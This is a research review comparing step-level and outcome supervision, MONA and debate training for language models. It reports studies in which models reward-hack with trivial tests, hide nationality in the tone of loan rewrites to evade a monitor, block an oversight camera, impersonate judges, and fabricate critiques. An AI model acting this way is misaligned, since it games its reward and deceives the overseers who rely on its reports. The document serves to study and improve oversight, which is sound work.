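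These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison unfair to both. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which all the models learned from the same solutions and the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. One small reward model learned to predict whether each final answer matched the key. Another learned to predict whether the large model marked the whole solution correct. A third learned to predict which steps the large model marked correct, up to the first mistake. The third did best at every amount of training data tested, and the second beat the first.

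Lightman and colleagues count a judgment of the whole solution as outcome supervision. By the definitions used here, it is closer to process-based feedback, since a solution with the right answer but bad reasoning can fail. It also resembles a debate verdict on a whole argument. The experiment suggests that judging the whole solution gives a better training signal than checking only the answer, and that pointing to the mistake gives a better signal than either.

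Labeling the first mistake helps most on hard problems. If a model fails a problem 95% of the time, one more "wrong" label carries only $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.07$ bits of information. If the failed solution has ten steps, each equally likely to contain the first mistake, identifying the step with the mistake adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

Uesato and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Lightman and colleagues' on whether step labels improve final answers. Lightman and colleagues think the number of labels explains this. In their own data, a small number of step labels gave about the same performance as a large number of answer labels, and this is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. The difference appeared only with many step labels.

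*Let's Verify Step by Step* describes its result as a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by choosing a safer method. Here, training on step labels, which the paper presents as safer, also performed better than training on answer labels. The paper leaves open whether this would hold outside mathematics.

There is also reason to doubt that Lightman and colleagues' result would carry over to debate and amplification. They mostly labelled solutions that their best reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because those were sure to contain a mistake the reward model had missed. In the smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The labellers could also see the correct final answer. Both choosing the solutions and labelling their steps therefore relied on an answer key, which would not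 be available for a question that nobody can check.

### When answer labels are enough

Step labels might help because they contain information that answer labels lack, or because current training methods don't extract the same information from answer labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue for the second explanation. They prove that if the data cover the steps the trained model will take, learning from answer labels needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

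Their method resembles working out the prices of groceries from old receipts that show only totals. Each solution has a total score. The learner looks for a rule that gives every step a score such that the scores add up to the totals, then trains on those step scores as if a person had supplied them. For a model trained in this way, the error in its estimated average score is at most of the order of

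$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of labelled solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules under consideration, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all combinations of situation and step, of how often the combination occurs under the trained model to how often it occurs in the old data. If the trained model takes a step that never appears in the data, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

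Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the options don't affect later situations, and the data come from choosing between them at random. A model that always takes the first option has $C = 2$, because each of its steps appears in half the data. Its complete solution appears, on average, only once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts. The theorem shows that learning from answers needn't depend on that much larger ratio, contrary to what researchers had expected.

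The theorem's guarantees may be weak for language models. A language model's situation is normally the entire text so far, so the situation at the last step contains the whole solution and the two ratios become equal. The guarantees for step labels also depend on $C$, so they are still similar to those for answer labels. Because the error grows like $H^{3/2}$ and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, solutions ten times as long could need a thousand times as many labels for the same guarantee.

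The theorem also assumes that a solution's score is the sum of the true scores for its steps. If each correct figure is worth a third of a point, the ledger solution with half-totals of 16 and 20 and a total of 36 has a summed score of one third, because only the total is correct. An answer check gives it full marks. A learner can work out from summed scores that the half-totals are wrong, but from answer checks it learns that they are fine. The result of Jia and colleagues is about how many labels a learner needs, and it doesn't solve the problem of answer checks rewarding bad reasoning.

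They also show how to turn outcomes into step rewards when a developer can finish a partial solution many times and count the successes. The reward should be the advantage, the change that a step makes to the chance of success:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage of a step is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the chance of success before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after it, with some fixed model finishing the solution. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 70% gets a reward of 0.3. A pointless remark that leaves it at 70% gets nothing, whereas a reward equal to $Q$ would give it another 0.7. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage works as a step reward whichever fixed model finishes the solutions, while $Q$ can lead to worse results.

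### What developers reward now

Most published training of reasoning models in 2026 relies on answers that a program can check. This approach is appealing because the rewards are reliable and hard to exploit when the checker is trustworthy (*VeriGate*, 2026). But a checker may reject a correct answer because of its formatting, so developers add rules for extracting and simplifying answers (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

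Less is public about the leading commercial models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts DeepSeek-R1, which it describes as trained only on outcome rewards, with OpenAI's o1 and o3. It infers that OpenAI used step rewards as well as outcome rewards, partly because the company had published the work of Lightman and colleagues, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained these models.

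Cost is one reason why step labels haven't spread further. According to *GRAIL* (2026), they require extensive human annotation or a trained verifier, and labels that a program generates often give worse results. Many developers therefore derive step scores from final answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) gives the example of Math-Shepherd, a method that samples several ways of continuing from a step and scores the step by how many of them end correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* builds this into its definition of a process reward:

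$$r_k = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

A reward that scores every step is still outcome-based if those scores are derived from the final answer, as the ledger labels were from the final total. When a recent paper reports success with "process rewards", readers need to check where the scores came from before counting the result as evidence for supervising reasoning.

Developers have returned to grading reasoning where there is no final answer to check. Proofs are the clearest case, because the statement is given and only the argument can be right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one model trained to write proofs and another, the verifier, trained to find flaws in them. The proof writer is rewarded for the quality of its proof and learns to fix problems before submitting it. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the flaws the verifier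 reports are real, which greatly reduces the number of invented ones. The developers then use more computation for verification to label harder proofs without human annotators.

The verifier has much the same role as the critic in a debate, and meta-verification corresponds to the judge's decision about whether an objection is sound. The grade covers the whole proof, but a proof consists of its reasoning, so it makes little difference whether the grade is called an outcome label or a process label.

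*LeanPRM* uses labels for individual steps to train a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This avoids the expense of experts and relying on another language model to judge the steps, at least for proofs similar to those that Lean could label.

Outside proofs, learned step scores mostly supplement an answer check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, mentions a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) gives one reason to keep the answer check. Its experiments trained a model with only half a billion parameters on step rewards alone, on answer rewards alone and on a nine-to-one mixture. With step rewards alone, the model often wrote long solutions whose steps were each plausible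 but contradicted one another. With answer rewards alone, it neglected the intermediate steps. Neither problem is surprising given what each reward leaves out, though larger models may fail in other ways.

### Ought's case for supervising process

One of two reasons Ought gave in 2022 for supervising process is that many outcomes arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. Its examples include forecasts over several decades, government policy and research on AI alignment. People already trust some work of this kind because of how it was done. Engineers had no series of similar telescopes to learn from, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

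The other reason is safety. An outcome measure can look good when the outcome itself is not. A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. If training never uses the measure, the system gains nothing by doing this.

Late outcomes don't force a developer to supervise the steps. If it would take thirty years to see whether a forecast comes true, experts can still rate the finished forecast today. That rating depends only on the final product, so it is outcome-based feedback, as is a debate verdict on a final answer. To complete its argument from late outcomes, Ought would have to show that approving the steps gives better forecasts than rating the result. The closest evidence for that comes from mathematics.

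Ought also anticipated that developers might optimise end to end anyway. They could start with a system whose parts each have a clear job, then adjust every part to improve the system's overall performance. This usually improves the results, but the parts stop making sense on their own. Image and language research followed this path, and the structured systems it abandoned are much worse than the end-to-end ones. Ought hoped process-based systems might also resist such changes, because a component that evaluates proposals would reject any that made the system harder to understand.

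A commenter on the post asked why operators of such a system would include that rule, given the strong pressure to optimise for results. The commenter thought cost was a more plausible defence. A company building a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network more cheaply than it could train one network for the whole task, because many products would share the expense. A reply added that operators have their own reason to care about process, since a system tuned only for results may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions.

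Where a program can check answers, practice since then largely supports the objection. DeepSeek trained R1 on outcomes alone, and many of the step scores now in use predict whether the final answer will be correct. For proofs, developers did start grading the reasoning, which supports Ought. But they did so because they had no final answer to grade, and the danger Ought described concerns developers who have an outcome measure and use it.

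Uesato and colleagues add that people can only endorse steps they understand. A company can train a system to design computer chips by measuring the chips' power consumption and area, but to supervise the design process it needs experts in chip layout. They write that for process-based training to compete in general, people will need to understand more than they do now, and name amplification and debate as two ways to help. On this view, the schemes are mainly ways of producing step labels rather than alternatives to them.

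### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Scoring steps doesn't remove the incentive to game outcomes if training also rewards what happens later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $i$ gets credit for its own reward and for every reward after it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives it credit only for that step:

$$\text{Ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

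The immediate reward is $r^I_i$, and the overseer's approval, $r^A_i$, is a judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking actions whose usefulness the overseer can foresee. The approval must not depend on what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, and then for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example with the same expected output every time, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the thorough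 tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that MONA gave the test-writing step no credit when the program later passed the tests.

In the second task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the researchers' invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning never mentioned it but still scored higher than should have been possible without using it. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities. It wrote fairly positively about one Welsh applicant, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it described the same income and expenses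 more negatively. The MONA version did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it isn't good evidence that the monitor's penalty led the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still used tone instead. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

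The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned a point for pushing one box into the hole, and the camera then ended the game. The agent could push in both boxes and score twice if it blocked the camera with one of them. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but there was often a middle range of planning lengths at which it did so without cheating.

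MONA's advantage disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the resulting decision was right. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through tone. Many of the automatic step scores described above are similarly produced by continuing a solution to the end. Kenton and colleagues' training method also works this way, sampling several versions of one debate turn and continuing each to a verdict.

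A further experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected agents in a series of auctions to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agents tried colluding and then went back to normal bidding, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The published tasks also had only two steps when they involved language models. They show how the method works but not how often it would be needed in practice.

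MONA resembles amplification by approval, in which a person rates the model's answer with help from copies of the model. In both, a model earns reward for its own step but not for making a later step succeed. Farquhar and colleagues name Christiano's earlier idea of approval-directed agents as a similar target. MONA applies the principle to actions with consequences in the world, while amplification applies it to answers in a tree of questions. The two could be combined, because MONA needs an overseer with good foresight and amplification is a way of giving a person more foresight. A debate verdict, by contrast, rewards an early statement for everything that follows, including a trap that the debater springs three turns later.

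### What foresight costs

MONA should keep an agent from learning strategies that look bad only in hindsight, but it also prevents the agent from learning good strategies whose value an overseer can't see in advance. For example, an overseer would not have approved AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can probably still notice and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

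In the ideal case, where the approval for an action exactly equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn after it, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best action at every step by the expert's own standards. There is also some evidence that choosing each step separately loses little or no accuracy in simple mathematics. One model that Uesato and colleagues trained treated each step as a separate task and chose it by its own score. It got 12.9% of final answers wrong, against 12.7% for their best model.

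Byrnes expects the burden to be far greater for AI that can carry out large projects on its own. Suppose such an AI is designing an airplane and proposes to email a supplier about the temperature at which a factory treats its steel bolts. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project would have to pick this email out of perhaps a million similar ones that would achieve nothing. To do that reliably, the auditor might have to repeat much of the project.

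Requests for information are even harder to evaluate. Suppose an AI says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether the rule is confusing but can't tell whether the AI understands it. An AI trained on the auditor's approval learns to request the information the auditor thinks it needs, which may differ from the information it lacks.

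Byrnes assumes systems that learn mainly by reinforcement and says his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also allows that, for the AI of 2023, process-based feedback might not reduce performance and might even improve it, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues. Judging a step in a school mathematics problem takes almost no context, whereas judging the email about bolts takes a great deal. The same difficulty arises in amplification when someone has to answer a subquestion without having seen the rest of the problem.

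Byrnes accepts the central safety claim that if training never rewards an action for its real consequences, it won't gradually strengthen a habit of seeking money or influence. But he thinks a capable system might still acquire long-term goals, because thinking about the future helps it predict what an auditor will approve. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

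### Steps that only look good

An overseer can mistakenly approve a bad step, and no limit on the agent's planning prevents that. In the programming task, a MONA agent could still write, in a single step, a program that looks up each expected test result and prints it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but shorter steps also leave more of the planning to the overseer.

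The way a system combines step scores can create another loophole. If it adds them, as the formula at the start did, a model can raise its total by writing more steps. Five steps that each score 0.9 total 4.5, and ten total 9. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores instead, which gives 0.59 for five steps and 0.35 for ten. This removes the incentive to pad, though a model might now skip steps that a reader needs. Scoring steps by their advantage avoids both problems in principle, but it makes the reward depend on the final outcome again.

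Learned reward models also make mistakes that training can exploit. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bonuses for good steps can favour fluent solutions with wrong answers. The paper's remedy is to compare wrong solutions only with each other. If three wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, subtracting their average of 0.6 gives bonuses of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Wrong solutions as a group then gain no reward from sounding good, and the right answer remains the main source of reward. This remedy needs an answer key to separate right solutions from wrong ones.

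*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes to replace the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step meets a fixed specification. Persuasive writing can't sway the program, but it tests only what is in the specification. For example, a rule that the first half-total must be a whole number would accept both 16 and 17.

When people judge the steps, the model is trained partly to persuade them. Byrnes expects explanations of proposed steps to grow more elaborate over training, then manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditor can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. He may be right about safety, but the manipulation would still ruin the labels. Debate is meant to address this by rewarding a second model for exposing false explanations, whereas training on approval alone rewards no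 one for finding them.

### The trace and the computation

Even a perfect judge of steps sees only what the model writes, so it can approve an explanation that doesn't reflect the computation behind an action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists such explanations among the ways AI agents fail, and includes process-based supervision among the safeguards for agents.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two properties that people often expect of a reasoning trace. Reasoning is verifiable if someone else can follow it to the same answer, which the study tested by asking a second model to predict the answer from the question and the trace. It is causally important if the model's own answer depends on it. A ledger trace with correct half-totals that the model never used is verifiable but not causally important.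 Step labels can encourage verifiability but do little for causal importance, because the labels would be the same whether or not the model used the steps.

As models get better at reasoning without writing it down, their traces need reveal less about how they reached an answer.

Uesato and colleagues warn that a model's written steps need not show its internal reasoning, though they make an exception for strictly modular systems. One response is to make the written steps necessary for reaching the answer. In the programs of Reppert and colleagues, for example, a later call may have only an earlier call's text to answer from. Amplification has some of this structure.

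The loan experiment shows that this isn't enough. The model made its decision from the rewritten application alone, so the text did affect the decision, but through its tone. Someone reading for the stated reasons would have found ordinary remarks about income and job security. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this code by changing the applicant's nationality and seeing the decisions change. They could run that test because they already knew which fact the model might be hiding.

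## What happens when models are trained on debate verdicts

Experiments that compare step labels with answer labels usually rely on an answer key. In debate training, the reward comes from a judge who may be wrong, and training pushes both debaters to find the judge's weak points.

Early experiments trained models to argue for an answer rather than to choose one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate on reading-comprehension questions after the debaters had trained against themselves. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer. In 2026 researchers began publishing experiments in which the model picks its own answer and learns from the verdict.

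### One model, two roles and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in AIME, holding back half of the problems for validation. The same network, with different prompts, plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed and can solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, as a new model would if its developer used the previous one to grade it.

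They compared four versions:

| Version | What the judge reads | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Her solution | Share of the judge's eight votes |
| One critique | Her solution and Bob's critique | The same, and Bob gets the remaining share |
| Critique and rebuttal | Both of these and her reply | The same |
| True answers | Nothing, because there is no judge | 1 if her final answer matches the key, otherwise 0 |

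The last version shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect signal. At their best points in training, Alice solved 72.63% of the validation problems with no critic, 74.74% with one critique and 77.30% with true answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge instead of the key.

The 45% is a rough estimate, based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with true answers. If the peak for true answers were 75.85%, the bottom of its stated range, the same two-point gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

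### Why the end of training matters more than the peak

A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Accuracy fell after its peak when there was no critic, but with debate it levelled off near its peak, so a developer who stopped late would lose little accuracy. Debate took longer to reach that level, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

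The difference comes from what happened to the judge. Kenton and colleagues measured its verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ do the same for the wrong answers. Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. Later she still solves 70, but the judge now accepts 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but the coefficient falls to 0.15. A wrong answer now earns almost as much reward on average as a right one, so training does little to reinforce right answers over wrong ones.

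In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held its level for much longer with one. Transcripts from the runs without a critic show how Alice won. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types from the top. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon if letter 8 was done by lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The right count is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive halfway through the afternoon. There was no Bob in this version, but Alice added made-up comments from the judge and from Bob, who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

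This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the same tricks. Bob also found real errors. In one problem, Alice gave a minimum of about 15.86 because she assumed that a cubic equation has three roots at a certain point. Bob replied that it has only one there, so the value can't occur, and the judge ruled against her.

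### How the critic won by length

Debate didn't work at first. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs, where Bob could write as much as he liked. The judge was biased toward longer arguments, so Bob's critiques grew until he won on almost every problem. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets the same reward for good and bad solutions and can't learn from it. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Bob has the easier job, because he writes his critique after reading the solution, while Alice has to prepare for every critique he might make.

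They therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, penalized him more the further he went over, and left his hidden reasoning unlimited. All three limits gave similar results. The drawback is that Bob may not have room to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them in some way.

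Neither the limit nor his instructions made Bob honest. The usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did. But conceding gives Alice the votes, and by the end he rarely conceded and sometimes quibbled over wording instead, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He behaved the same way with another prompt that told him to argue against Alice as strongly as he could.

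To test whether Bob could have done better, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. When they rewarded him for classifying her answers correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, he improved only slowly. So the judge is part of the limit, and it may be too noisy to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a good critic helps only a judge that checks the critic's claims.

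### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge was most robust with a critique and a rebuttal, less robust with a critique alone and least robust with no critic, and accuracy followed the same order. The rebuttal, which had made no difference to the standard judge, raised the weakened judge's validation accuracy nearly to what the standard judge achieved with one critique.

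The arguments got worse. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used capitals, bold type and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone.

Kenton and colleagues accept some lying by Bob. They compare him to a motivated defence attorney, whose job is to attack the solution as hard as possible, and note that only Alice's first response matters once the model is in use. But the same network plays both roles, so the network that learns to invent quotations as Bob will later answer users' questions. The experiments didn't measure whether the habit carries over to those answers. Separate networks would avoid the problem but need twice the memory.

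In another test, the researchers told Alice to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and in some runs they also told Bob to persuade the judge to give the wrong verdict. Alice obeyed at first, sometimes openly, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs. This also happened without a critic, though debate again gave a higher peak and a more reliable judge. With the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors until the end of training.

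This is probably because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. An instruction in a prompt is also easy to train away. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. They did not test misaligned behaviour learned in earlier training, which they leave to future work.

### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had a less reassuring result. It trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on an easier set of competition problems, again with a weaker judge and with versions that used no critic or true answers. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It condemned nearly every solution in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic sometimes called the solution correct at first,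 then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference in reward between its attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 5% after the critic learns tricks that make the judge reject more answers. A right answer still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one on average. That is half the original difference, so the solver learns more slowly, but it still learns to favor right answers. Without a critic, the judge may end up accepting everything, which would eliminate the difference.

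Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and its judge could grade them well. They think this is why the other team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the model's later gains may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

The critics' length is another likely cause. The 768-token limit also applied to each public turn, so the Qwen critic could write several times as many words as Bob, who was limited to 150. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar takeover in their own runs before they added word limits. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in the version with one critique. Length can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit but kept rising in the Qwen experiment.

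### Selecting debates instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive, and when one fails, the cause may be the rules of the debate or the training settings. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated these two causes in 2026 by replacing training with selection. For each problem, its researchers collected 50 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500. A weaker model scored every debate.

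Better play then means choosing better branches. If the solver draws $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$ and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution with rank $r$, counted from the bottom, wins with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

For $N=50$ and $n=10$, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected and one in the middle has almost none. The researchers applied the same rule to the critic, but favoured critiques that lowered the solver's score. They could then strengthen either player without changing the other.

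The tests covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding one critique per solution removed this effect, and choosing the strongest of many critiques gave almost no further benefit. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs.

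This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic, possibly because training can produce tricks that selection can't. Picking the best of ten outputs can only select what the model would already write fairly often, and it treats each problem separately. Alice's habit of impersonating the judge worked on almost any problem, so training could strengthen it across all of them at once. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. An adaptive critic may matter most against tricks like these. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect them and that its results on the value of a stronger critic are inconclusive.

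| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How play improved | Training | Training | Selection among samples |
| Room to improve | Considerable | Little, before the limit on reasoning | Considerable, by choice of problems |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of the critic on the judge | Verdicts stayed reliable for longer | More correct solutions rejected | Less reward hacking where it occurred |
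| Value of improving the critic | Apparently essential | Led to exploitation | Too small to detect |

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

All these verdicts are about the final answer, so the reward is outcome-based. The critique still makes the reasoning matter, because Bob often has to find the faulty step to show that an answer is wrong, and Alice is more likely to beat him if her steps are sound. But she can still win with a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

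Nobody measured how often this happened. Kenton and colleagues checked only final answers and acknowledge that a model could get them right through flawed reasoning. Their measure of the judge also depends only on final answers, so if the judge rejects a correct answer because its argument is broken, the verdict counts as an error and lowers the coefficient. The gain of two points therefore doesn't show whether debate made the reasoning sounder. Researchers could find out by checking a sample of the solutions with right answers for trace errors, as Uesato and colleagues did.

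One side experiment shows that making steps visible isn't enough to improve accuracy. Kenton and colleagues asked Alice, without a critic, to write her solution as short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The reward still depended on the judge's ruling on the final answer.

Critics can also be right for the wrong reasons. Arcadia Alignment gives an example in which a program has to compute how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the program gives 6. The winning critic claims the answer is 4, and the judge gives the program no chance of being correct. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach one end and then four more, on average, to reach the other. The verdict is correct, but the critic rejects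 the program because of a false figure. A reward based on that verdict would reinforce the critic's false calculation.

The proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* had the same weakness. It could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it cited were made up, so its developers added meta-verification. A debate designer could similarly make part of Bob's reward depend on whether his objection is true, though this would require a way to judge each objection.

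*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) comes closer to rewarding the reasoning directly. It trains one model to solve problems and another to judge each section of the solution, rewarding the judge for detecting errors correctly. This raised AIME 2024 scores over strong reinforcement learning baselines by 7.3 points for one small model and 10.0 for another. But the solver's reward combined the judgments with a check against the true answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge's feedback would work without known answers.

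### The missing comparison

No published experiment compares the main kinds of feedback in debate and amplification under equal conditions. It would start from one model and one weaker judge, with the same problems, the same computing budget and an answer key used only for measurement. The researchers would train the model in three ways:

1. In a debate where the judge rules on the final answer.
2. In a debate where the judge rules on the last disputed step.
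3. By amplification, with the judge as the overseer.

The closest published work is a benchmark. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that earlier studies asked the wrong question by measuring how accurate the judge becomes. If a judge simply believed whatever a mostly truthful model said, it would be very accurate while providing no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

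$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, a modest incentive to be truthful.

Their software can change the scheme while keeping the models and the judge the same. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave a stronger incentive than one-sided argument or a judge working alone. Letting the judge question a single adviser gave the weakest incentive. The test didn't include amplification, and it used instructions rather than training to make models argue for true or false answers. The measure could apply to versions of amplification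 where an overseer rates the model's answers, but not to imitation, where nobody argues for an answer and so there is no such score to compare.

In a survey, Syed and colleagues compare debate with reward models for single steps and with recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate other models. They similarly conclude that it is too early to rank the three methods for AI agents in real use. The evidence for step rewards comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps are easy to check.

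Mathematics would also be a poor choice for the missing experiment, because a bad step usually makes the answer wrong, so the three kinds of training could produce similar results. Yes-or-no questions about long documents would separate them better. Even a worthless argument leads to the right answer about half the time on those questions, so a model rewarded only for correct answers could do fairly well with reasoning that a ruling on the disputed step would penalize.
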